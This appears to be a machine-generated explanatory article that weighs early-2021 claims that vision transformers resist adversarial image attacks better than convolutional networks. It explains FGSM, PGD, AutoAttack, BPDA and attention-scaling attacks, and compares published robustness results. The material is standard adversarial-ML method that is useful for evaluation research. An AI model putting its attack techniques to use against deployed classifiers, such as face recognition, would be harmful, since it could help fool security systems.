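# Early 2021 claims that vision transformers are inherently more adversarially robust than convolutional networks

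## The networks, the attacks and the three papers of spring 2021

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. It cuts the picture into square patches and processes them with a mechanism called self-attention. Google researchers introduced it in October 2020. From 2012 until then, nearly every leading image classifier had been a convolutional network (CNN), built from small filters that slide across the picture. An attacker can often make either kind of network give a wrong answer by changing the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example.

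In March and April 2021, three research groups tested whether vision transformers resisted such attacks better than convolutional networks. One group concluded that transformers were clearly more robust, another that they were at least as robust if trained on enough data, and the third that they offered no extra security. The answer matters in practice because image classifiers are already used where somebody may want to fool them, such as in face recognition and self-driving cars. If transformers were inherently harder to fool, an engineer could gain some security simply by choosing one over a convolutional network.

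### Filters and patches

The usual convolutional baseline is the ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its filters are mostly 3×3 grids of weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the same weights and passes on the sum. A number in an early layer therefore depends only on a small neighbourhood of the picture. The network shrinks its grid of numbers in stages, from 224×224 at the input to 7×7 near the end, so filters in later layers cover more of the picture. It combines information from opposite corners only after many layers. "Res" stands for "residual", because each block of layers computes y = F(x) + x, where x is the block's input and F is the part that training adjusts, so the block has to learn only a correction to its input. This makes very deep networks easier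 to train, and He and colleagues trained one with 152 layers.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) dropped the stack of filters. Its ViT-B/16 model (the base size, with patches of 16×16 pixels) cuts a 224×224 picture into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, three colour values per pixel, and a trainable matrix maps these to a vector of 768 numbers. The network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's position in the image, and puts another learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The resulting 197 vectors pass through 12 layers.

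Each layer begins with self-attention. The layer multiplies every vector by three trained matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one patch, it takes the inner product of that patch's query with the keys of all 197 vectors and divides each product by √d, where d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the update is the average of the values under those weights. For all the vectors at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

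Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these operations in parallel, each with d = 64, and follows them with a small two-layer network that processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token to choose a category.

A patch in the top left corner can thus affect one in the bottom right in the first layer. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, convolution has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn nearly all of this from its training pictures. This put ViTs at a disadvantage on ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Trained on ImageNet alone, without strong measures against overfitting, they scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. Pretraining,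 a first round of training on a much larger collection before fine-tuning on ImageNet, removed the deficit. The larger collections were ImageNet-21k, with 14 million pictures, and Google's in-house JFT-300M, with about 300 million.

An early ViT and an ordinary ResNet-50 therefore differ in both architecture and the number of images they were trained on. If one proves more robust, the comparison alone cannot show which difference is responsible. Two other families of network help separate the two.

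Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, had already given large ResNets the kind of pretraining that the early ViTs would get. BiT-S is pretrained on ImageNet itself, BiT-M on ImageNet-21k and BiT-L on JFT-300M, so the letters refer to the size of the dataset, not the network. The largest BiT has 928 million parameters (adjustable weights), against 86 million in ViT-B/16. BiT also replaces the ResNet's usual normalisation layers, so it differs from a ResNet-50 in more than its training data. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, BiT-L classifies 87.5% correctly and a large ViT with the same pretraining data 87.8%.

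In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) removed the data difference by training the ViT-B architecture on ImageNet alone, with heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures). The resulting model, DeiT, reached 81.8% accuracy at the standard resolution. They presented a smaller version, DeiT-S, as the counterpart of ResNet-50. Some DeiTs also use distillation, in which an extra token learns to reproduce the label that another network, the teacher, gives to each picture. Touvron and colleagues found that a convolutional teacher worked better than a transformer teacher, probably, they thought, because the student inherits some of the assumptions built into convolution. This makes it hard to use a distilled DeiT in a comparison of pure architectures.

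### How an attack works

Researchers usually study attacks under a limit on the size of the change. Let x be the picture, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. The loss L is the number that training drives down, and it is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves the problem

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

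The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε, the attack radius. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit image stores 256 levels per colour, so the smallest change it can record is 1/255, or about 0.0039. In the usual untargeted attack, the attacker succeeds if the network gives x + δ any wrong label.

Such small changes can do so much damage because they add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a single linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the output by εmn. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so a shift of one grey level (1/255 on a 0-to-1 scale) moves the output by about 590m, although no single pixel has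 visibly changed. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur in them. This argument does not depend on convolutional filters. The paper also notes that one adversarial example often fools networks with different architectures, which gave little reason to expect that replacing convolution with attention would help.

The same reasoning gave them a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

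x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, and each pixel value then moves by the full ε in a single step.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for a multi-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), as the standard attack. It takes smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient after each one:

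xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here "clip" limits each pixel to the range from x − ε to x + ε by setting any value outside it to the nearest endpoint.

For example, if ε is 4 grey levels (about 0.016) and α is 3, a pixel that starts at 120 must stay between 116 and 124. If its gradient is positive at the start, the first step moves it to 123. The other pixels have moved too, so the attacker computes a new gradient on the altered picture. If the gradient for this pixel is still positive, the second step takes it to 126 and the clip brings it back to 124. If the gradient has turned negative, the pixel returns to 120. FGSM would have put the pixel at 124 in both cases, because it uses only the gradient at the original picture. PGD is usually the stronger attack because a change that raises the loss at the original picture can lower it a few grey levels away.

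No such attack is certain to find the worst possible δ. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses lay close together. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not find a much better δ. But their pictures came from two collections of small images, and their work predates the ViT by three years. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against a perfect attacker. When one network scores higher than another, it may really be harder to fool, or the attack may have worked less well on it. Researchers built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, to reduce that uncertainty.

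Both formulas use the network's gradient, so the attacker needs its weights. An attack computed with the weights is called a white-box attack. An attacker without them can compute the altered picture on a different network, the source, and try it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it is normally weaker. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 pictures, to resist attack. It kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks and 46% against the strongest white-box attacks they tried.

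### Three papers, three claims

The main reason to expect an advantage for transformers came from research on language. In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) found that language models built on self-attention were more robust to adversarial changes than recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, and offered a theoretical explanation. All three papers of 2021 cite this result. It was weak evidence about vision transformers at best, because the comparison was with recurrent networks, not convolutional ones, and because attacks on text swap whole words or characters, whereas attacks on images change thousands of pixels by tiny amounts. Some researchers had also conjectured a different cause for the robustness of language transformers, the enormous amount of text in their pretraining. The ViT's design also gave some reason to expect a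 disadvantage, because nobody knew how cutting an image into patches with hard edges would affect robustness.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) published *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* in March. They claimed that ViTs pretrained on a sufficient amount of data are "at least as robust as the ResNet counterparts" on a broad range of perturbations. This claim allows for equal robustness, and it covers much more than adversarial attacks.

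On 29 March, the first version of *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* by Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) made the stronger claim that ViTs are more robust than CNNs under both white-box and transfer attacks. They credited the "transformer structure" rather than pretraining, because CNNs pretrained on even larger datasets had done no better than ordinary ones. They proposed that ViTs are more robust because they learn less of the fine, high-frequency detail that attacks on CNNs exploit. By "structure" they meant the plain ViT, and they thought that T2T-ViT, a variant that merges neighbouring patches step by step, might be "inherently less robust".

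*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, April 2021) came to the least favourable conclusion. The researchers wrote that ViTs provide no additional security over BiTs or conventional ResNets against a white-box attacker. They saw a use for transformers only against attackers without access to the weights, because adversarial examples seldom transferred between families of network.

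These claims conflict less than they seem to, because "at least as robust" and "more robust" can both be true. Mahmood and colleagues were studying security, and a network that fails on almost every attacked picture is insecure even if another network starts failing under a slightly weaker attack. A ranking like the one Shao and colleagues reported can therefore appear at one attack strength and disappear at another without either paper being wrong.

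### What "inherently" would require

Of the three groups, Shao and colleagues came closest to calling the advantage inherent. In the first version of their paper, they attribute it to the network's structure and refer at the end to the "intrinsic robustness of ViTs". If the advantage is intrinsic to the architecture, it should appear when researchers replace convolution with self-attention and keep everything else the same, and it should persist when they change the attack, the training data and the training method.

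Each of these conditions rules out another explanation for the lead. A better attack may erase the lead if the first attack failed because of gradient masking, where the network's gradients are misleading to an attacker. Mahmood and colleagues stress that such a failure does not make the network secure. If the lead disappears once both networks have the same pretraining data, it came from the data. The same reasoning applies to augmentation, distillation and the rest of the training method.

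The 2021 papers tested the effect of the training method less than any other condition. Almost all the networks they compared had standard training, which uses only ordinary pictures. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the pictures during training and teaches the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Its effect can be far larger than the differences between networks with standard training. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network with standard training misclassified 89.4% of images attacked with FGSM, while the same kind of network misclassified 17.9% after adversarial training. Of the three papers, only the one by Shao and colleagues tried adversarial training on a ViT, in what it called a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, with 20 passes through the data to limit computation. The rest of the evidence comes from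 networks that were not trained to withstand attacks, so even a real advantage among them may be weak evidence of which architecture would be the better starting point for a defence.

Keeping everything else the same is difficult because there is no neutral way to train both kinds of network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a plain recipe on ImageNet favours the ResNet, and Touvron and colleagues made the ViT architecture competitive on the same data largely by changing the recipe. A single matched comparison can therefore favour one side by accident. The reasonable test of "inherently" is whether the transformer stays ahead under several recipes, including ones that suit the CNN.

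### Photographs that are hard without an attacker

Many statements that ViTs are robust come from tests with no attacker. Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran several such tests alongside their adversarial ones. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, to ordinary test pictures at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet categories. ImageNet-A holds unmodified photographs known as "natural adversarial examples". Its compilers used the mistakes of a trained ResNet-50 to help select the photographs, so the collection may be harder for ResNets by design, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues warn.

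Tests on these collections involve no gradient, no limit ε and no search for the worst case. They measure how a network copes with pictures unlike those it trained on, which matters for a camera in fog but is little evidence of how the network would handle a deliberate attacker. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also ran an intermediate test, in which an attacker shifts and rotates each picture, trying 2,511 combinations of 9 × 9 shifts and 31 angles. This is a worst-case search, but it limits the shifts and angles rather than the ℓ∞ size of the change.

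The same networks can rank differently on the two kinds of robustness. ViTs trained only on ImageNet did worse than ResNets of comparable size on the corrupted pictures and the renditions, but they appeared more robust than those ResNets under PGD with a radius of one grey level. The condition "when pretrained on enough data" therefore comes mainly from the tests without an attacker, and a reader who quotes the paper's summary as a finding about adversarial attacks is applying that condition to a different experiment.

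## How large a change each paper allowed the attacker

The three papers allowed very different attack radii (ε), which can be converted to grey levels by multiplying by 255. Shao and colleagues tested radii from 0.001 to 0.01. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used 1/255 in their PGD test. Mahmood and colleagues used 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, and 0.062 on ImageNet, which is 62 times the smallest radius Shao and colleagues tested.

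| Paper | ε | Grey levels | Largest whole-level change within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.26 | none |
| Shao and colleagues | 0.003 | 0.77 | none |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 0.0039 | 1 | 1 |
| Shao and colleagues | 0.005 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Shao and colleagues | 0.01 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Mahmood and colleagues, CIFAR | 0.031 | 7.9 | 7 |
| Mahmood and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.062 | 15.8 | 15 |

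Mahmood and colleagues probably meant 8 and 16 levels, although their rounded figures are slightly lower. None of the three papers tested a radius between 2.6 and 7.9 levels, so the most favourable paper and the least favourable one have no radius in common. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that, on a 224×224 picture, an attacker with ε = 0.001 can change a single unit's output by about 150 times the unit's average weight, and an attacker with ε = 0.062 can change it by about 9,300 times that weight.

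The table assumes that ε limits the change to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, as Mahmood and colleagues explicitly define it. The conversion for Shao's radii depends on whether the attack program applies the limit before or after normalisation. In this step, software prepares a picture for the network by subtracting a mean from each colour value and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 in the usual ImageNet settings. A limit applied after normalisation would allow a pixel change only 0.225 times as large. Shao's radii would then run from 0.06 to 0.6 of a grey level, all too small for an 8-bit file to record. The same nominal ε would also allow different pixel changes for networks with different normalisation settings, which could affect their ranking.

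### What a quarter of a grey level can show

Under ε = 0.001, the attacker can change a pixel value of 120 to anything between 119.745 and 120.255. Saving the picture as an 8-bit file rounds it back to 120. The same happens to all 150,528 values in the picture, so the saved file is identical to the original and the network gives the same answer as before the attack.

At ε = 0.003, a pixel with value 120 can reach 120.765, which rounds to 121. That is a change of one full level, or 0.0039, so the saved picture breaks the attacker's limit. *DMS* (2024), a paper on saving attacked images, points out that some programs cut off the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest level. That would turn 119.745 into 119 and break the limit even at ε = 0.001. The only whole number within either limit is 120, so on stored pictures a radius below 1/255 allows no attack, and every network's robust accuracy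 would equal its clean accuracy.

Researchers knew about the rounding problem well before 2021. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, warned that rounding cannot be ignored when an attack makes very small changes. They let their attack use fractional values, rounded the result, and where necessary repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. The repair never failed, and they reported success rates only for the rounded pictures. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding made almost no difference to attacks with large changes, but could undo attacks that stopped just across the border between two categories by pushing the picture back to the correct side. The method in *DMS* uses the gradient to choose which way to round. An attacker allowed to change pixel values by several levels can therefore work around rounding, but one limited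 to a quarter of a level cannot, because no other whole value is within that limit.

Results at ε = 0.001 and 0.003 are therefore not evidence about a realistic attack on an image file. They measure local sensitivity, or how close ordinary pictures lie to the point where the network changes its answer. For a correctly classified picture x, let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the network wrong. Against a perfect attacker, robust accuracy at radius ε is

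R(ε) = the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which r(x) > ε

R(ε) never rises as ε grows. A test at a single radius measures one point on this curve, and two networks can differ widely at one radius and be equal at another. Their curves can also cross, in which case neither network is more robust at every radius.

In the November 2022 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues report that all the networks they compared had close to zero accuracy under attack at ε = 0.01. The same networks can do no better at 0.062, or about sixteen grey levels, because the attacker can still make every change allowed at 0.01. Shao's results therefore gave reason to expect transformers to fail at sixteen grey levels, however large their lead at a quarter of a level.

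### Mahmood's white-box experiment

Mahmood and colleagues tested that larger range with untargeted white-box attacks. On ImageNet they attacked three ViTs, two BiTs and two ordinary ResNets. The ViTs included ViT-L/16, a larger model with 24 layers, which they tested at two image sizes. The BiTs included the largest one, BiT-M-R152x4.

Besides FGSM, they ran five attacks that take many steps:

- PGD took 20 steps, each one-twentieth of the radius. On ImageNet a single step was 0.0031, already more than the whole of Shao's second-smallest radius.
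- The momentum iterative method (MIM) carries forward the gradients of earlier steps, which helps it past small bumps in the loss.
- Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows.
- The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- BPDA, an attack designed to get around gradient masking, served as a check for it.

For each attack, they used 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly and counted how many it still got right. The attack results below are percentages of those images. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that the network gets right under attack, so the 60.9% for BiT-M-R152x4 becomes about 52%. This doesn't change the order of the networks under FGSM or any result of zero.

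| ImageNet, ε = 0.062 | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BPDA | PGD, MIM, C&W and APGD, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3% | 23.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16, 224×224 | 82.0% | 27.9% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16, 512×512 | 85.4% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 79.9% | 28.7% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | 85.3% | 60.9% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.5% | 11.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 18.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

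Four of the attacks fooled every network on every picture, so only the two weaker ones showed any differences between networks. Under FGSM, the large BiT did far better than both versions of ViT-L/16, which is the opposite of the supposed transformer advantage. This isn't good evidence that convolution helps either, because the ordinary ResNets, which are also convolutional, did worst. The gap between BiT-M-R50x1 and the two ViT-L/16 results is too small to matter, because the margin of error with 1,000 pictures is about three percentage points.

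The large BiT's 60.9% under FGSM is also a poor measure of how hard the model is to fool. PGD found a successful change within the same radius for every picture tested. FGSM missed them, probably because its single step can go in the wrong direction where the loss curves sharply, as *Defensive Quantization* (2019) notes. A high score under FGSM alone therefore doesn't show that a model is robust.

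On CIFAR-10 the group used eight networks, including ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, and ViT-R50, a hybrid of transformer and ResNet.

| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BPDA | PGD | MIM | C&W and APGD, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 98.6% | 37.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.9% | 39.5% | 20.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.1% | 56.3% | 28.7% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
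| ViT-R50 | 98.6% | 40.8% | 13.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 97.5% | 66.0% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 98.7% | 85.2% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 92.8% | 23.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-164 | 93.8% | 29.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The BiTs are again the most accurate under FGSM. Under PGD and MIM, the transformers still classify a few pictures correctly and the convolutional networks classify none, but this small advantage disappears under C&W and APGD.

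The CIFAR-100 results are another reason to distrust the FGSM ranking. BiT-M-R101x3 has the highest accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10, at 85.2%, but the lowest of the eight networks on CIFAR-100, at 1.2%, with the same architecture, pretraining and radius. Mahmood and colleagues describe the results on the two datasets as extremely similar, which is true for the strong attacks but not for FGSM.

RayS, a different kind of weak attack, uses only the label the network returns and searches by trial and error, with up to 10,000 tries per picture in this study. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of about eight levels, the four networks with transformer layers kept between 8.2% and 22.9% under RayS, while no BiT or ResNet kept more than 3.7%. Under FGSM at the same radius, the BiTs did better than the transformers.

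### Why a row of zeros cannot rank the networks

When a test is so hard that every network scores zero, the scores can't show which is more robust. Statisticians call this a floor effect. Suppose a change of half a grey level is enough to fool one network on a typical picture, and another network needs a change of one and a half levels. A test at one level separates them clearly, but at sixteen levels both fail on everything. At a tenth of a level both would pass, which is called a ceiling effect.

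If no picture out of 1,000 survives an attack, the true share of survivors is very probably below 0.3%, so none of these networks would protect against an attacker who has the weights and can make changes of up to sixteen levels. Mahmood and colleagues are therefore right that their ViTs offered no additional security in this setting. The zeros don't support their conclusion that ViTs are "just as vulnerable" as CNNs if that means the two kinds of network are equally sensitive, because networks that all score zero at these radii could still differ when changes are limited to one level.

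### Which radius is the fair one

One reason to test small radii is the floor effect. Networks with standard training can be ranked only at radii where some of them still succeed, and for many of them that means a level or less. Small radii also measure local sensitivity. If replacing convolution with attention moved the point of failure from half a level to a whole one, that would be worth knowing about the architecture even if it stopped no attacker. Fractional changes can also occur in practice. Software often shrinks a large photograph before classifying it. If it averages four pixels into one and keeps fractions, raising one of the four by a level raises the average by a quarter of a level. However, an attacker who controls the photograph could just as easily make a larger change.

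The main argument for conventional radii is that a change of several levels is still hard to see, so an attacker need not stop at a quarter of a level. *Defensive Quantization* describes eight levels as a common choice for this reason. Mahmood and colleagues went to about sixteen on ImageNet and still saw very little difference between the original and altered pictures they printed. Networks can still be compared at a conventional radius. At eight levels, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues stayed well above the floor. Mahmood's experiment reached the floor because it combined a conventional radius with networks that nobody had trained to resist the attack.

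Results at small radii can support the claim that one network with standard training is less sensitive than another, but not advice to choose a transformer for security, because an attacker can use a larger change. Bhojanapalli's radius of one level allows only the smallest change that an image file can store.

Researchers still use very small radii to compare networks with standard training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained networks, including ResNets and ViTs, on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. They tried ℓ∞ radii from a quarter of a level to one level and chose 0.375 of a level, because enough images withstood the attack at that radius across the whole group of networks. In their main test they limited the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, to 0.25. Spread evenly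 over a 224×224 picture, this limit allows a change of about a sixth of a level per value.

The "budget" in their title is the number of attack steps, which they varied at a fixed radius. In the ℓ2 test, ViT-B/16 resisted the attack on 60.1% of its correctly classified pictures after 10 steps of PGD, but on only 8.4% after 200. Under the ℓ∞ limit, it lost 27.7 percentage points between 10 and 100 steps, the largest loss of any network. EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, lost 1.8 points, and a small ViT trained without labels lost 2.8. Even with a radius small enough to avoid a floor effect, the ranking can be misleading if the attack stops too early.

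## Whether the transformers' lead was a failure of the attacks

Shao and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack as well as PGD. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, and under it the plain ViTs were ahead of the convolutional networks at the smallest radii. That lead could still reflect a failure of the attacks. PGD and most of AutoAttack follow the network's gradient, and if that gradient is close to zero or points the wrong way, they miss changes that would have fooled the network. This problem, called gradient masking, makes measured robust accuracy too high.

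Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Nobody designed the ViT as a defence, so any masking in it would be accidental. Accidental masking can come from rounding errors inside the network, for instance, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes networks that appear to learn masking without any design feature that would cause it. In such cases a researcher may be unable to tell whether a network masks its gradients, because the right attack may not have been found yet.

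### The standard warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking and warn that some cases may show none of them. Most of these signs can be checked against the 2021 results.

- One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks. A multi-step attack that does worse than a single step has probably got stuck. In the experiments of Mahmood and colleagues, PGD fooled every network more often than FGSM did, on all three datasets.
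- Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them. On CIFAR-10, RayS, which needs no gradient, fooled the transformers less often than C&W and APGD did. Shao and colleagues also used transfer attacks as a check of this kind.
- Very large changes still fail. An attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture, so success should reach 100%. In Shao's tests, PGD with a radius of 0.1 (about 25 grey levels) reduced all three plain ViTs to 0.0%.
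- A larger radius does not help the attacker. ViT-S/16, a smaller ViT, fell steadily under PGD, from 77.6% on unaltered pictures to 55.4%, 24.6%, 10.2% and 1.0% as the radius grew from 0.001 to 0.01.
- Random guessing finds changes that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the radius. Shao and colleagues report no such search, although one of AutoAttack's four attacks is a random search that needs no gradient.

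These results rule out gradient masking severe enough to keep accuracy high however large the change to the image. They are much weaker evidence about the lead itself. The comparisons with FGSM and RayS used radii of about eight and sixteen levels, while the lead exists at about one level or less. A network could pass every test on the list and still have gradients poor enough to lower PGD's success rate by several percentage points at ε = 0.003. Shao and colleagues also report AutoAttack's four attacks as one figure, so their results don't show whether the random search succeeded on images where the gradient attacks had failed.

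*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, recommends doubling the number of attack steps and confirming that the success rate does not rise. This test can catch smaller failures of an attack. Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that ViT-B/16 can fail it badly when the attack is short, because the model's accuracy fell sharply between 10 and 100 steps. Their perturbation radius was between the two smallest that Shao and colleagues tested, using 40 attack steps.

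The checklist also recommends a varied set of attacks. Shao and colleagues tried one of a different kind from the rest, ADef, which bends the image slightly. ViT-S/16 kept 12.4% accuracy under this attack, and four convolutional networks kept between 10.8% and 11.8%. The researchers considered this consistent with their other results, but the differences are too small to count as a lead in a test of 1,000 images.

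### A loss curve that levels off

Shao and colleagues argue that ViT-S/16's advantage over ResNet18 was not due to their attacks stopping too early. They plotted each network's loss against the number of PGD steps, where the loss is −log p and p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The ViT's loss levelled off at a much lower value than the ResNet's.

A plateau shows only that PGD has stopped improving. PGD also stops at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even if a point with much higher loss exists elsewhere within the radius. Masked gradients, too, would make the curve flatten early at a low loss. At ε = 0.003, ViT-S/16 kept 24.6% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD but 6.0% under AutoAttack, so PGD had missed a successful change within the same radius for about three quarters of the images that withstood it.

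The plot also covers the wrong radii. Shao and colleagues drew the curves for 0.01 and 0.03, but at 0.01 PGD had already reduced ViT-S/16 to 1.0% accuracy and ResNet18 to 0.1%, so there was hardly any lead left to explain. When accuracy is this low, the loss mostly reflects how confidently wrong a network is. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, while one that gives it a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, even though both have misclassified the picture. The lower loss may mean only that a network spreads its probabilities more evenly.

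PGD was also too weak against convolutional networks, so its weakness against transformers does not show that their lead was an artefact. At ε = 0.001, replacing PGD with AutoAttack cut the accuracy of ResNet50-32x4d, a variant of ResNet-50, from 28.2% to 13.2%, and that of ViT-S/16 only from 55.4% to 48.1%, so the lead grew from 27 points to 35. At ε = 0.003 the lead shrank from 21 points to about 6, partly because the ResNet's accuracy under PGD was already only 3.2% and could not fall much further. The poor convergence of PGD therefore explains most of the lead at ε = 0.003 but none of it at ε = 0.001.

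### Why the BPDA results add little

Mahmood and colleagues included Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) in their tests to make sure that the self-attention layers were not masking gradients. BPDA is meant for networks with a layer that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few coarse levels before classifying the picture. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so no gradient reaches the pixels. The BPDA attacker runs the picture forward through the real network, including the rounding, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had left its input unchanged. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack usually succeeds.

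Self-attention is differentiable everywhere. To use BPDA on a ViT, the attacker has to choose a layer to replace and a substitute for it. Mahmood and colleagues describe the method in general terms and don't name such a layer. Their version of BPDA did worse than PGD on every network they tested, including the ordinary ResNets, where there was no particular reason to suspect gradient masking.

A test for masking is informative when it beats the ordinary attack, but BPDA did worse. Either there was no masking to correct or the test was badly set up, and the results do not show which. The settings may be at fault, since the group ran BPDA for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.5 and PGD for 20 small steps. C&W and APGD had already reduced every network's accuracy to zero at the same radii, so a better attack could not have lowered it further. Those zeros are stronger evidence against masking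 than the BPDA results, but only at eight and sixteen levels.

### Lost gradients inside the attention layers

Gradient attacks may work less well on transformers because they make little use of the attention weights. A self-attention layer computes a weighted average of values, so an attacker can change its output by changing either the values or the weights. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) reports that in pretrained ViTs the gradient through the weights is often much smaller than the gradient through the values, so ordinary attacks mostly change the values. Attacks aimed directly at the scores from which the layer computes its weights did better against ViTs and DeiTs. The paper deals mainly with patch attacks, which alter one small region of the picture, so it does not show how large the effect is for tiny changes spread over every pixel.

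Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, trace the problem to the softmax function and the way computers store very small numbers. Softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into weights aᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is

∂aᵢ/∂zᵢ = aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

If there are only two patches and their scores differ by 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the derivative is about 0.1. If the scores differ by 20, the smaller weight and the derivative are both about two billionths. If they differ by more than about 104, the smaller exponential underflows, meaning it is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent and is stored as zero. One weight is then exactly 1, and the other weight and the derivative are exactly 0, so the attacker gets no information about how to shift the network's attention.

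Such gaps occur in networks with standard training. Jain and Dutta plotted the difference between the largest and second-largest scores in a ViT-B/16 on images from 100 ImageNet categories. The horizontal axis runs to about 40 for the first layer, 200 for the sixth and 1,000 for the twelfth.

Their remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor λ below 1 before the softmax:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(λQKᵀ / √d) V

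With λ = 0.1, a gap of 20 shrinks to 2, and the gradient becomes usable again. Jain and Dutta's (2024) method, Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS), picks a separate λ for each attention layer and then runs an ordinary attack on the rescaled network. It sets the λ values from training images before the attack begins (*Supplementary*). The main experiments use an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 and a radius of eight levels. GAMA, in the last row, is another multi-step attack, stronger than PGD.

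| Robust accuracy, without → with AAS | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66.5% → 61.0% | 33.5% → 28.0% | 32.1% → 28.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 61.1% → 58.0% | 30.0% → 27.0% | 29.8% → 26.1% |
| GAMA | 59.8% → 57.6% | 29.0% → 26.1% | 28.1% → 25.6% |

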